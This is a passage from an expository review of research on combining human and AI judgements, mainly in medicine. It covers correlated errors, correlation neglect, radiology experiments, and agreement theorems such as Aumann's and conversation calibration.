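Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, found a similar result with language models. Neuroscientists and three versions of Llama 2, a model from 2023, had to pick the real summary of a study over one with altered results. The models were slightly more accurate than the scientists, yet adding a human improved every team of models, and a human helped a model more than a second model did. Without the confidence ratings, this advantage disappeared. The researchers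 avoided stronger models and chose the set of questions with the smaller gap, because they expected a much better partner to remove the benefit. The experiment therefore shows that people can help a machine that is a little better than they are, but not whether this holds for larger gaps.

More recent work on correlated errors is discouraging. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) proves, within its own model, that once the correlation between the partners' errors passes a critical level, no way of combining their answers beats the better partner. Its predictions of team accuracy closely matched the results on the distorted photographs. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) derives conditions on forecasting errors and finds that current models do not naturally meet them on a range of real-world questions. Prompting the models to err in the opposite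 direction from people had little effect, so the remedy may have to come during training.

### No fixed rule is safe

The best weights depend on facts about the pair, such as how correlated their errors are, and a doctor looking at a percentage on a screen rarely knows these facts. Simple rules such as averaging the two probabilities or following whoever is more confident do not require them, but Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) prove in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* that no such rule is safe in every case.

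One theorem about joint decisions assumes that two partners each give a probability that the answer to a yes-or-no question is yes. Both are calibrated, so when a partner gives 80%, the answer is yes in 80% of those cases. A rule combines the two probabilities into a yes or a no, and always gives the same answer for the same pair of probabilities. Its accuracy is the share of answers it gets right. Nothing is known about how the partners' opinions relate to each other. Under these assumptions, any rule that doesn't essentially always follow the same partner will be less accurate than the worse partner in some situation.

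This can happen in the following example, which is based on the method of their proof. A doctor and an AI system each give the probability of illness for each of 34 patients.

| Patients | Doctor | AI | Average | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 40% | 80% | 60% | Healthy |
| 2 | 40% | 100% | 70% | Ill |
| 12 | 100% | 80% | 90% | Ill |
| 3 | 80% | 40% | 60% | Healthy |
| 2 | 100% | 40% | 70% | Ill |
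| 12 | 80% | 100% | 90% | Ill |

Both partners are perfectly calibrated on these 34 patients. The doctor, for example, says 80% for 15 of them, and 12 of those are ill. If each partner calls a patient ill whenever their probability is above 50%, each gets 29 patients right. Averaging the two probabilities gets only 28 right, because it calls everyone ill, and following the more confident partner does the same. One partner's 80% is no longer accurate once the other has said 40%, because every patient here with that combination is healthy. Anyone with a record of past cases could learn this and get all 34 right.

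The theorem concerns the worst case, so a hospital can't use it to estimate how often averaging will fail. It also depends on scoring each answer as right or wrong. Peng and colleagues point out that if the partners' probabilities are scored by squared error instead, the average is never worse than the worse partner. They leave open whether the theorem extends to questions with more than two answers. Still, the theorem shows that well-calibrated confidence isn't enough by itself.

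There are three ways to combine the two partners' judgements. The first works when their errors are independent, because their opinions then add up in a known way, but two readers of the same scan seldom make independent errors. The second is to let one partner decide every case except those in which the other is certain. This suits a doctor whose job is to catch a system's glaring mistakes, but "certain" has to mean never wrong, so 95% sure is not enough. The third is to learn from past cases how the two partners' opinions relate, which requires data on both partners and on what turned out to be true.

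### Finding the cases where a person helps

*Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024) offers a method for this third way. It sorts cases into groups within which no algorithm that could feasibly be used for the task can usefully predict the outcome. The 1,000 patients in the earlier example, whose records did not show who was taking aspirin, would form such a group. Within each group, the method fits a straight line that predicts the outcome from the human's opinion. If the human knows nothing useful about that group, the line is flat and the opinion has no effect on the prediction.

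The method comes with a guarantee. Let *Y* be the outcome, *H* the human's prediction, and α the largest covariance with the outcome that any of the algorithms has within a group. Then, within each group,

error(line) ≤ error(best algorithm) − 4 Cov(*Y*, *H*)² + 2α,

where error means average squared error. The human can be much less accurate overall and still improve the predictions, as long as their opinion tracks the outcome where the algorithms' predictions do not.

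The researchers tried this on 500 chest X-rays, comparing three radiologists with eight leading algorithms at detecting a collapsed lung. Neither side was clearly better overall. But among the 148 patients (29.6%) whom all eight algorithms called positive, every radiologist's judgements correlated more strongly with the truth than any algorithm's did.

That sounds like a large territory for human judgement, but the published rates show how little of it turns into right answers. They imply that 106 of the 148 patients had the condition, so the algorithms were right about 106. The first radiologist correctly cleared 18 healthy patients but missed 17 sick ones, for a total of 107. The third also got 107, and the second only 97. The algorithms' correlation was zero simply because they gave everyone the same answer. (The answer key was also the majority view of five other radiologists, which may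 have favoured the humans.)

The radiologists' opinions were still informative. In this group, 72% of patients had a collapsed lung. The rate was 79% among patients the first radiologist called positive and 49% among those they cleared. This difference could justify a second scan, even though it barely changes the best yes-or-no answer.

People may add more when they can see more than the X-ray. In *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024) studied emergency patients with bleeding in the gut, for whom hospitals use a risk score based on nine items of information. For most values of the score, doctors' decisions to admit or discharge still predicted which of the patients with that score would come to harm, so the doctors were evidently using information that the score left out. But a nine-item score is fairly easy to add to, and a system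 that read the doctors' notes might recover some of that information.

### Who wins the disagreements

A rule that uses only the two opinions ignores whatever else the person deciding knows about the case. The formal conditions that Campagner and colleagues derive allow the final answer to depend on the situation as well as on the two opinions, so the no-free-lunch theorem does not apply to their pairs.

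Their most general theorem covers even pairs that abandon an answer both partners had given. It states that a pair achieves complementarity exactly when, for each partner, it corrects more of that partner's wrong answers than it spoils of their right ones. This follows from what it means to be more accurate, so it isn't a discovery about people or machines. The theorem can't predict which pairs will succeed, but it shows which cases to count.

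The counts from their seven clinical studies are revealing when limited to cases where the clinician and the AI initially disagreed.

| Study | Disagreements | AI right | Final answer right | Complementarity? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 507 | 56% | 49% | No |
| Heart traces (ECG) | 256 | 68% | 55% | No |
| Endoscopy, bleeding | 1,510 | 68% | 52% | No |
| Endoscopy, inflammation | 931 | 57% | 56% | No |
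| Endoscopy, colitis | 1,154 | 45% | 58% | Yes |
| Endoscopy, colorectal | 2,572 | 42% | 69% | Yes |
| Spinal X-ray | 97 | 48% | 86% | Yes |

The radiologists reading knee scans settled about half of their disagreements with the AI correctly. In the two endoscopy studies in the middle of the table, the clinicians settled 56% and 58% correctly, but only the second pair achieved complementarity, because the AI was right in 57% of the disagreements in the first study and 45% in the second. As the AI gets better, clinicians have to judge disagreements better to avoid making its answers worse.

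More impressively, the orthopaedists with the spinal X-rays chose the right answer in 86% of their disagreements with the AI, although neither their first answers nor the AI's were right in much more than half of them. They also changed their answers 26 times when the AI had agreed with them, which corrected 10 and made 16 wrong.

It is unclear why some clinicians chose so well. The spinal and colorectal studies, which had the largest gains, were the only two that used real AI systems. In the other five, the researchers simulated the AI's advice, and simulated mistakes may lack the signs that a clinician could learn to recognise. But in the spinal and colorectal studies the human was also a better judge than the AI to begin with, which may explain the gains instead.

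## Shared evidence and double counting

A doctor and an AI system often make correlated errors because they have looked at the same evidence, and a doctor who overlooks this may count that evidence twice. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* gives the example of a disease that affects one person in a thousand. The doctor and the system each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. A flag from either one alone means only a 6.5% chance of disease, because healthy people are so much more common. If both flag the patient on the basis of different evidence, the chance is 83.1%. But if both react to the same shadow on the same X-ray, so that whenever one flags a patient, the other does too, the second flag adds nothing and the chance is still 6.5%. A doctor who took the system's agreement as independent confirmation would wrongly put it at 83.1%.

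Economists call this mistake correlation neglect. The harm depends on how much evidence the partners share and how much their expertise differs.

### A common pool of cues

The same paper models this. A human has to estimate a quantity, such as the price of a house, and the loss is the average squared error. Background knowledge of what houses usually cost gives the human a starting estimate with precision τ₀. The human and the AI also each have some cues from a large pool, and each averages its own. Every cue equals the true price plus some independent noise. The precision of each average, τH for the human and τA for the AI, is proportional to the number of cues in it, so τA/τH measures the gap in expertise.

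The overlap λ is the fraction of the AI's cues that the human already has. It can't be larger than τH/τA, because the two can't have more cues in common than the human has in total.

In this model, progress in AI raises τA but leaves λ roughly constant, at least until the AI gets a new kind of data or people change what they look at. Suppose a person knows a fifth of all the cues an AI could obtain. If the AI picks up cues at random, the person will already know about a fifth of them, whether the AI has a hundred or a million.

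The effect of AI advice then has two parts:

benefit of advice = value of its new information − cost of misusing it.

The value of advice is how much a person's error would fall if they used the advice perfectly. It is never negative, because a perfect user can ignore useless advice. Using advice imperfectly leads to more error than using it perfectly, and the advice does harm only when this extra error exceeds its value.

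A perfect user separates what is new in the AI's estimate from what it repeats. The new part has precision

τ(new) = (1 − λ)² / (1/τA − λ²/τH),

and the perfect user's loss is 1/(τ₀ + τH + τ(new)). Someone who neglects the overlap knows how precise each estimate is but weights them as if they were independent. With *T* = τ₀ + τH + τA, that person's loss is

1/*T* + 2λτA/*T*².

The first term would be the whole loss if the estimates were independent, and the second is the extra loss from their overlap. The loss is 1/(τ₀ + τH) for the human alone and 1/(τ₀ + τA) for the AI alone.

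These formulas determine who does best. Advice improves on the unaided human if τA is greater than (2λ − 1)(τ₀ + τH), which is always true when λ is below one half. With more overlap than that, a weak AI makes the human worse, which the paper calls impairment. The AI alone does better than the assisted human once τA exceeds

[τH − 2λτ₀ + √((τH − 2λτ₀)² + 8λτH(τ₀ + τH))] / 4λ.

Complementarity occurs between the two thresholds and becomes impossible when λ reaches ½ + τH/(2(τ₀ + τH)). The table gives the results for τ₀ = τH = 1.

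| Overlap λ | Human alone is best | Complementarity | AI alone is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Never | τA below 10.8 | τA above 10.8 |
| 0.1 | Never | τA below 5.7 | τA above 5.7 |
| 0.5 | Never | τA below 1.41 | τA above 1.41 |
| 0.7 | τA below 0.80 | τA from 0.80 to 1.06 | τA above 1.06 |
| 0.8 | τA below 1 | Never | τA above 1 |

The human alone has a loss of 0.500. If the AI has a precision of 0.4 and an overlap of 0.7, perfect use of the new information in its advice would reduce the loss by 0.011, to 0.489. Double counting instead raises it to 0.514, which is 0.025 more than with perfect use.

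Rearranging the second threshold shows that a double-counting human improves on the AI as long as the AI already has less than a fraction ½ + τH/(2(τ₀ + τA)) of the human's evidence. When the AI is far ahead, this fraction is only slightly more than half.

### A tenfold gap

Now let the AI be ten times as precise as the human, with τ₀ = τH = 1 and τA = 10. The human alone has a loss of 0.5 and the AI alone 0.0909.

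| Overlap λ | Share of the human's evidence that the AI has | Perfect use of both estimates | Double-counting human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 0.0833 | 0.0833 |
| 0.05 | Half | 0.0888 | 0.0903 |
| 0.1 | All | 0.0909 | 0.0972 |

At this gap, even a 5% overlap means that the AI already has half of the human's cues. The double-counting human still improves on the AI, but by less than 1%. At 10% overlap, the AI has all of the human's cues. A perfect user would adopt its estimate, but the double-counting human gives their own opinion a tenth as much weight as the AI's and has a loss 7% higher than the AI's.

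The human is much better off with the AI in every row, since even the worst loss is less than a fifth of the human's loss alone. Double counting matters here only for deciding whether the human should have the last word. Keeping the human adds little, because even with no overlap, the pair's loss is only about 8% below the AI's.

### Exchanging opinions instead of evidence

Even someone who combines two opinions perfectly loses some precision by not seeing the evidence behind them. Suppose a house has three surveys, each with a precision of 0.5. The human has averaged surveys 1 and 2, and the AI has averaged surveys 2 and 3. Each average has a precision of 1, and λ is 0.5. If the partners pooled all three surveys and weighted them equally, their estimate would have a precision of 1.5.

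If they exchange only their averages, their best estimate is the average of the two. This gives survey 2 half the weight and the others a quarter each, and the precision is only 1.33. Knowing about the overlap doesn't help, because nobody can remove survey 2 from an average without knowing its result.

The same loss occurs at a tenfold gap. With an overlap of 0.05, pooling all the cues would give a loss of 0.0870, compared with 0.0888 for perfect use of the two estimates. About half of what the human could have added to the AI disappears because the partners exchange conclusions instead of cues. Double counting then wastes about another third. This is a good reason for a doctor to tell the system that the patient takes aspirin, rather than give it her own estimate that the operation is 60% likely to be safe.

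### Do people count evidence twice?

People often double count shared evidence in laboratory experiments. In *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, Enke and Zimmermann (2019) had people estimate an unknown number using four computers' independent estimates. Some participants saw all four estimates. Others saw computer A's estimate and the average of A's estimate with each of the other three, which gave them the same information. If A's estimate is 200 and the others are all 100, the second group sees 200, 150, 150 and 150. Those four numbers average 162.5, but the original estimates average 125.

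The participants knew how the computers produced the messages, so they had the information they needed to undo the repetition. Enke and Zimmermann report a median score of 0.68, on a scale from 0 (undoing it completely) to 1 (ignoring it). The median was still 0.65 when participants earned about twice as much. In a simpler version of the task it was 0.00, so most people can correct for shared evidence when the correction is easy. It is rarely easy with AI advice, because a radiologist, for example, doesn't know which features of an X-ray influenced the system.

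### The radiology experiment

For *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues hired 227 radiologists to read chest X-rays from a set of 324 past patients. The radiologists gave a probability for each possible abnormality and said whether it needed treatment or follow-up. Sometimes they saw only the X-ray, and sometimes they also saw the AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, or both. The AI had no access to the history. "Accuracy" here means agreement with the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

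To see how advice changes a radiologist's mind, researchers need the same person's opinion of the same patient with and without it, but the radiologist may remember the patient. Agarwal and colleagues therefore used three designs:

- 159 radiologists read 60 patients once each, 15 in each of the four conditions.
- 33 radiologists read 60 patients in all four conditions, with at least two weeks before they saw a patient again.
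- 35 radiologists read 50 patients without the AI and then again with it.

The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, although it was an academic system from 2019. It scored 0.85 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A statistical formula that combined its predictions with the radiologists' unaided opinions scored 0.88, so those opinions contained information that was missing from the AI's predictions.

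The AI's predictions moved the radiologists' probabilities about 18% closer to its own but did not significantly improve their average accuracy. Seeing the clinical history, by contrast, reduced their error by 4%. AI advice had no significant average effect because its gains and losses cancelled out. It improved accuracy when the AI gave an abnormality a very low probability, and reduced accuracy when the AI's prediction was uncertain. It also helped radiologists who were unsure, but made those who were already confident that nothing was wrong less accurate.

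Giving the AI too little weight cannot explain the harm, because a radiologist who makes only this mistake still moves in the right direction and is better off than with no advice. Agarwal and colleagues therefore compared several models of how radiologists revise their opinions. The models use log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the chance that something is true to the chance that it is false, because independent pieces of evidence add up on that scale. In the best-fitting model, radiologists gave their own opinion a weight of 0.88 and the AI's evidence a weight of 0.26, where both should be 1, and they treated the AI's evidence as independent of their own.

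An invented case shows how this can move an estimate in the wrong direction. In it, 10% of patients have an abnormality. A radiologist notices a suspicious shadow and puts the chance at 60%, then sees that the AI puts it at 30%. On its own, the AI's 30% is evidence for the abnormality because it is well above the usual 10%. Using the estimated weights, the radiologist raises the estimate to 67%. But if the AI saw the same shadow and found it less suspicious, the radiologist should probably have lowered the estimate.

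The researchers estimate that the AI's prediction pointed the wrong way like this in 22.5% of readings, where the advice increased the average error by 0.042. In another 25.1%, a radiologist who treated the AI as independent would move in the right direction and not too far, and the advice reduced the error by 0.095. Correlation neglect predicts the direction of both changes but is less accurate about their sizes. The fitted model implies a reduction of only 0.018 in the second group.

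The experiment is good evidence that skilled people misuse AI advice in a way that simple distrust can't explain. It is weaker evidence for the thresholds in the cue model, because Agarwal and colleagues did not measure λ and their radiologists gave the AI far less weight than the double-counting human in that model does.

### Distrust and other ways of using advice

People may not always combine evidence as either model assumes. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) asked 377 people to estimate from photographs of faces the probability that each person was over 21. (The DGP, or data-generating process, is whatever produces the advice.) An AI then said whether the person was more likely over or under 21, and participants could revise their answers. Two other rules predicted these revisions better than the formula that fitted the radiologists. Under one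 of these rules, people whose opinion already fits the AI's verdict don't change it, and everyone else moves part of the way towards an opinion that does fit.

When the AI agreed that the person was over 21, participants who already put the chance of that above about 62% hardly changed their estimates on average. Fewer than half of the participants individually met the researchers' test for having such a cut-off. The average result fits poorly with the double-counting account, in which agreement makes people too sure. However, the participants saw only the AI's verdict, while the radiologists saw a probability that they could compare with their own.

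*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) adds distrust to the same team's earlier cue model. In the new model, which covers yes-or-no questions, β is the share of the proper weight that a person gives to the AI's evidence. A person who ignores overlap risks impairment only if the overlap, λ, exceeds 1 − β/2. Someone with full trust is at risk above an overlap of 0.5, and someone with half trust only above 0.75. Distrust limits the damage from a weak AI that repeats what the person knows, but it does harm when the AI is strong. At an overlap of 0.5, the AI alone overtakes a fully trusting person when it is 1.62 times as capable as they are, and a half-trusting person when it is 1.41 times as capable.

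Kong and colleagues estimated these quantities from an earlier experiment, ChatBench, in which online workers answered exam questions before and after seeing a response from GPT-4o or a small Llama model, both now old. Working alone, they got 61.2% right, and with help they got 82.4%. Those with GPT-4o reached 85.1%, but GPT-4o alone would have scored 88.4%. Those with Llama did about as well as Llama alone.

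The estimated overlap was 0.07 for GPT-4o and 0.13 for Llama. Since both models answered the same kinds of question, this difference counts against the idea that λ is a property of the field rather than of the AI. Overlap also varied by subject, from about 0.20 in mathematics to roughly zero in moral reasoning.

As the tenfold example shows, a small overlap can include everything the less capable party knows. By the new model's formula for accuracy, scores of 61% and 88% imply that GPT-4o was about 18 times as capable as the workers. At that gap, an overlap of 0.06 would include everything the workers knew. The estimates are too rough to show that GPT-4o had all of the workers' evidence, but an overlap of 0.07 doesn't mean that the workers had much to add.

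The data rule out complete neglect of overlap but can't show how aware of it the workers were. The β of about 0.29 suggests heavy distrust, but it probably exaggerates the workers' mistake. Kong and colleagues calculated the proper weight from how often each model answered a question correctly in up to 50 attempts, while a worker saw only one response. People who can't tell which answers are reliable have good reason to be cautious.

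A simulation by Kong and colleagues supports this reading. When a worker and the AI disagreed, the simulation replaced the worker's choice with that of a rule that used the worker's confidence and the AI's accuracy on each question. With GPT-4o, the rule followed the AI in about 92% of disagreements, while the workers followed it in 70%, and the rule raised accuracy by 2.6 percentage points. With Llama, the rule did 1.4 points worse than the workers, who could read the AI's reasoning and sometimes see that it was wrong.

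### Training AI on what people miss

Developers can reduce the overlap by training AI to supply information people lack. One method, residual learning, trains a system to predict the part of the answer that the human's information doesn't explain. In the cue model, reducing λ always helps if the AI's precision stays the same. This result fits the earlier experiment on distorted pictures, in which the specially trained model helped people more than an equally accurate ordinary one.

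*ComplLLM* (Guo, Hartline and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to written evidence by training a language model to read a text alongside an existing recommendation and point out findings that the recommendation had missed. The model earned a reward only for findings that were in the text and would improve the best possible decision. In one test, 232 people judged whether conversations with a chatbot were toxic, after seeing how one demographic group of raters had judged them. An answer counted as correct if it matched the majority view of a much broader group.

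People got 49.8% right with no further help, which is about chance, and 60.9% with the trained model's findings. A direct prediction from another model was on paper the most informative aid, but people who received it got only 48.2% right. The participants could already read the whole conversation, so the findings helped by drawing attention to evidence they had overlooked or didn't know how to use, rather than by adding new evidence. This result is encouraging for people who design advice, but it doesn't show what would happen with experts, or with an AI much better than its users.

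An AI that specialises in what people miss can also lose their trust. *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (Amin, Yin and Khanna, 2026) models a person who ignores advice when confident and otherwise follows it with some probability. That probability falls each time the AI contradicts the person on a case they feel sure about. Suppose the person is right in 60% of the cases they feel unsure about. A specialised AI is right in 90% of those cases but disagrees with the person in 40% of the cases they feel sure about, so the person follows its advice only 60% of the time when unsure. The person's accuracy on the unsure cases is then 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 60% = 78%. With a less specialised AI that is right in 85% of the unsure cases and disagrees in only 10% of the others, the person would follow the advice 90% of the time and reach 82.5%.

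Amin and colleagues propose using two models. One imitates the person's judgement and advises when the person is likely to be confident, and the other specialises in cases where they are likely to be unsure. In simulations based on real people's accuracy and confidence, this raised joint accuracy by up to 9% compared with an ordinary AI.

Under this proposal, an AI that imitates someone's judgement agrees with them without adding evidence, and a person who neglects correlation will mistake that agreement for confirmation. The simulation can't show this effect because the confident people in it ignore the AI. A real doctor might become more confident in a wrong diagnosis and skip a test that would have corrected it.

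### Must automation win in the end?

According to the cue model, if people always neglect the overlap between the AI's advice and what they already know, a sufficiently capable AI will do better without them. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* describes automation as unavoidable, but only if people never get better at using AI. A perfect user never does worse than the AI alone, so in this model automation is better only when people misuse the advice. Training could raise the level of AI capability at which that happens, and so could a display that shows users which parts of the advice are new to them. Experiments are needed to find out whether people learn from feedback on their decisions.

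The prediction also requires the AI to acquire more than half of the human's evidence. The model allows for cues that no AI can reach, such as what a doctor notices at the bedside. If these cues make up at least half of the doctor's evidence, the AI can never acquire enough, and the doctor improves the AI's estimates however often she double-counts the rest.

The improvement may be too small to justify consulting the doctor, though. If the AI is 100 times as precise as she is and their evidence doesn't overlap, her opinion reduces the loss by only about 1%. This follows from the assumption that evidence consists of many small cues, none of which matters much more than the others. The model leaves out single cues that can reverse a decision to operate, such as the doctor learning that the patient takes aspirin.

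## Reaching agreement by exchanging opinions

Partners who exchange only estimates can sometimes work out each other's evidence. Suppose the three surveys in the earlier example value the house at £300,000, £320,000 and £370,000. The human has the first two and estimates £310,000, while the AI has the last two and estimates £345,000. An outsider could only average the two estimates, but the human has the £320,000 survey. If she knows that the AI averaged it with one other, she can calculate that the other came to £370,000, and she revises her estimate to £330,000, the average of all three. The AI can work out the £300,000 survey in the same way, so they agree on the figure they would have reached by pooling the surveys.

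Most estimates are harder to decode. Economists and computer scientists have studied the general case, in which two partners take turns stating an estimate and each revises their own after hearing the other's.

### Aumann's theorem

A prior is the probability someone gives to an event before seeing any evidence, and a posterior is the probability they give afterwards. Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved that if two people have the same prior, and their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, then those posteriors are equal, even if the two people have different evidence. Something is common knowledge when both people know it, each knows that the other knows it, each knows that the other knows that, and so on without end.

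For the proof, suppose it is common knowledge that a doctor puts the chance of illness at 60% and an AI system puts it at 70%. The doctor must say 60% in every situation consistent with this common knowledge, or her 60% would not be common knowledge. The chance of illness across all these situations together must therefore be 60%. The same reasoning about the AI's estimate makes it 70%. But a shared prior gives only one probability of illness across the same set of situations, so the two estimates can't differ.

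It isn't enough for each partner to know the other's figure. Aumann has an example with four equally likely situations, which in medical terms looks like this:

| Situation | Patient | Doctor's evidence leaves open | AI's evidence leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Ill | A, B | A, B, C |
| B | Healthy | A, B | A, B, C |
| C | Healthy | C, D | A, B, C |
| D | Ill | C, D | D |

Suppose A is the true situation. The doctor puts the chance of illness at 50% and the AI puts it at 33%. The doctor can work out the AI's figure because she has ruled out D, and the AI can work out hers because it would be 50% in any situation. They still disagree because the AI can't be sure that the doctor knows its figure. The AI's evidence leaves C open, and in C the doctor could not tell whether the AI's figure was 33% or 100%.

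The doctor and the AI reach agreement by telling each other their estimates. When the AI gives its 33%, both can rule out D. If the situation were C, the doctor would now know that the patient was healthy and would say 0%. Instead she repeats her 50%, which rules out C and raises the AI's estimate to 50%.

### How long agreement takes

Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982), in *We Can't Disagree Forever*, proved that such a conversation always ends in agreement after finitely many rounds if each partner's evidence can take only finitely many forms. Each statement may rule out some possibilities, and eventually further statements rule out no more. They also showed that, for any number of rounds, there is a case in which both partners repeat the same conflicting figures until the last round and then suddenly agree.

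Almost any conversation could be rational. *Rational Dialogues* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 2023) shows that ideal reasoners could produce any finite series of probabilities, as long as neither disagrees with a partner who claims to be certain. In one of its dialogues, an expert says 75% every time, while the less informed partner answers 25%, 25% and then 75%. A single transcript therefore can't show that a doctor who resists an AI is being stubborn, but results over many cases can. In the kidney trial, for example, doctors rejected about half of the AI's correct suggestions.

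A conversation that ends eventually might still last for centuries. Aaronson, in *The Complexity of Agreement*, showed that it need not. For two ideal reasoners with a common prior to come within ε of each other with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to exchange on the order of

1/(δε²)

messages of two bits each. For a fixed δ, that is about 1/ε² bits. In each message, a partner only has to convey whether their estimate is well above, well below or close to that of an imaginary outsider who has heard the conversation but has no private information.

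The bound is easiest to understand when the partners state their full estimates. If an estimate differs from the previous one by more than ε in at least a share δ of cases, its average squared error is at least δε² lower, because the partner giving it has used everything the previous estimate revealed. For a quantity between 0 and 1, the average squared error is also between 0 and 1, so such a drop can happen at most 1/(δε²) times.

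The partners need at most about 1,000 messages, ignoring a constant factor, to come within 10 percentage points of each other in 90% of cases. That is far too many for a doctor to exchange about one patient, though many conversations would be much shorter. The limit doesn't depend on how much either partner knows, so it is the same for a doctor and a system trained on ten million scans as it is for two doctors.

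Ideal listeners also change their minds far more than real people do. In Aaronson's example, Bob thinks there is a 5% chance that someone will build useful quantum computers by 2050. Alice hears this and says 90%. If both are ideal reasoners with a common prior, she should expect his next estimate to be 90% on average, whereas a real listener might only go up to 10% or 15% out of politeness. Of the things to which Alice gives a 90% chance, 90% will happen, so an ideal listener's estimates for those same things must also average 90%.

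Such reasoning takes enormous computation. If 10,000 yes-or-no facts describe the world, an ideal reasoner needs a probability for each of 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible situations. Aaronson therefore also considers partners with limited computing power, who can calculate the quantity in question for any given situation and draw random situations consistent with what either partner originally knew. By adding a little random noise to their messages, they can imitate ideal reasoners so well that no referee could reliably tell the difference. The number of steps again doesn't depend on how much they know, but it is exponential in 1/(δ³ε⁶). With ε and δ both at 0.1, the exponent is on the order of a billion, which Aaronson accepts is not practical.

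### Agreement without accuracy

Two partners can agree and still miss what their combined evidence shows. Suppose each sees one of two random bits and has to estimate the chance that the bits differ. Both say 50%, so they agree immediately. If they had told each other their bits, they would have known whether the bits differed. Kong and Schoenebeck (2022), in *False Consensus, Information Theory, and Prediction Markets*, call this a false consensus.

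The same could happen with a transplant that works only if the donor and the patient have the same tissue type, of which there are two. The doctor knows the patient's type and the AI has the donor's. If both types are equally common, each puts the chance of success at 50%, although their combined information would show whether the transplant will work.

Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis noted in 1982 that such cases are mathematically rare, because with a randomly chosen prior, a single exchange of probabilities almost always gives the same result as pooling the evidence. Suppose that 51% of donors are type A. The doctor will then say 51% for a type A patient and 49% for a type B patient, so her figure reveals the patient's type. But this works only if she states the figure exactly and the AI can decode it. If she rounds it to "about half", the false consensus returns.

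Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner (2021), in *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals*, found a more robust condition. They call the partners' evidence substitutes if it has diminishing returns, meaning that learning one partner's evidence helps less when one already has the other's. Using average squared error, this means

error(AI's evidence) − error(both) ≤ error(neither) − error(doctor's evidence).

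The left side is the value of the doctor's evidence to someone who already has the AI's, and the right side is its value to someone who has neither. In the transplant example, the left side is 0.25 − 0 = 0.25 and the right side is 0.25 − 0.25 = 0, so the condition fails. The condition must hold at the start and for every narrower set of possibilities that a conversation could leave open. When it does, partners who nearly agree are also close to the estimate they would reach by sharing all their evidence.

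One way to get substitutes is for the two partners' evidence to be independent once the truth is fixed, as when a doctor and a system make unrelated errors about the same disease. For this case, Kong and Schoenebeck give a short proof using mutual information. Let *X* be the truth, *E*₁ and *E*₂ the partners' evidence, and *C* the conversation so far. Then

*I*(*X*; *E*₁, *E*₂ | *C*) ≤ *I*(*X*; *E*₁ | *C*) + *I*(*X*; *E*₂ | *C*).

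The left side is all the information the conversation has not yet revealed, and the right side is the sum of what each partner could still contribute alone. Once the partners nearly agree, neither can contribute much alone, so little can be missing in total. The inequality fails for the two hidden bits, where the left side is one bit and the right side is zero.

Under the condition of Frongillo and colleagues, shared evidence does no harm between ideal reasoners, although it leads real people to count evidence twice. If both partners have exactly the same evidence, the second copy adds nothing, which is the extreme case of diminishing returns. Ideal reasoners can still miss evidence that means little until someone combines it with the other partner's.

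### Replacing ideal reasoning with a track record

*Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) assumes neither ideal reasoning nor a common prior. In its model, a doctor and an AI discuss a new case each day and then learn the outcome. They can reason in any way, as long as their estimates of the probability that the patient is ill pass a test called conversation calibration. Across all the days when the doctor has just said 40% and the AI answers 70%, the patient should turn out to be ill 70% of the time. The same must hold for every pair of estimates in every round, and for the doctor's answers to the AI.

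The earlier example of 34 patients shows what this adds to ordinary calibration. The doctor gave 40% and the AI gave 80% for three of those patients, all of whom were healthy. The doctor and the AI were each calibrated, but an AI that still gave 80% after hearing the doctor's 40% would fail the new test. An AI that had learned from past cases would answer 0%. Conversation can therefore avoid the no-free-lunch theorem of Peng and colleagues, which covers only fixed rules for combining two opening opinions.

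If both partners pass the test over enough days, their figures come within ε of each other after at most 1/(ε²δ) rounds on all but a share δ of days. This matches Aaronson's bound with much weaker assumptions. Their final figures also have a lower squared error than either partner's first figures, and longer conversations reduce it more. If they exchange only recommended actions, such as whether to operate, the limit falls to 1/(εδ), where ε is now how much worse than its own each partner may consider the other's recommendation. With ε and δ both at 0.1, the limit is 100 rounds instead of 1,000.

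Collina and colleagues also provide an efficient method that makes any existing model approximately pass the test, whoever it talks to. Nobody can apply it to a doctor, who would have to learn from experience. If both partners round their probabilities to the nearest 10%, there are 121 pairs of figures in each round. At 100 cases per pair, the doctor would need 12,100 cases, more than a year's work for a radiologist who reads 50 scans a day. If each partner instead recommends one of two actions, there are only four pairs, and the doctor would need 400 cases. So for a human partner, exchanging recommendations looks much more realistic than exchanging probabilities.

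A doctor could also pass the test without contributing anything. If the AI is calibrated and she repeats its figure every time, her answers are calibrated too, and she and the AI agree immediately on the AI's opinion. The accuracy guarantee doesn't prevent this, because her "first figure" is what she says after hearing the AI's figure.

*Collaborative Prediction* (Collina, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) closes this gap with a stricter test. On the days when the partners gave a particular pair of figures, each partner's figures must be at least as accurate as the best rule, from some chosen family of rules, that uses that partner's own evidence. A doctor who copies the AI's figures would fail. The AI gave 80% for 15 of the 34 patients. If the doctor repeated 80% for all 15, she would ignore her own evidence, which perfectly separates the 12 ill patients from the 3 healthy ones.

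The guarantee is correspondingly stronger. If the rules are weighted sums of the items of evidence and the conversations are long enough, then over many days the partners' average error becomes at least as low as that of the best weighted sum of all the items either partner has. They achieve this without ever showing each other any evidence. *Collaborative Prediction* also proves that in some problems the conversation is necessary, because no formula applied to the two opening predictions can do as well.

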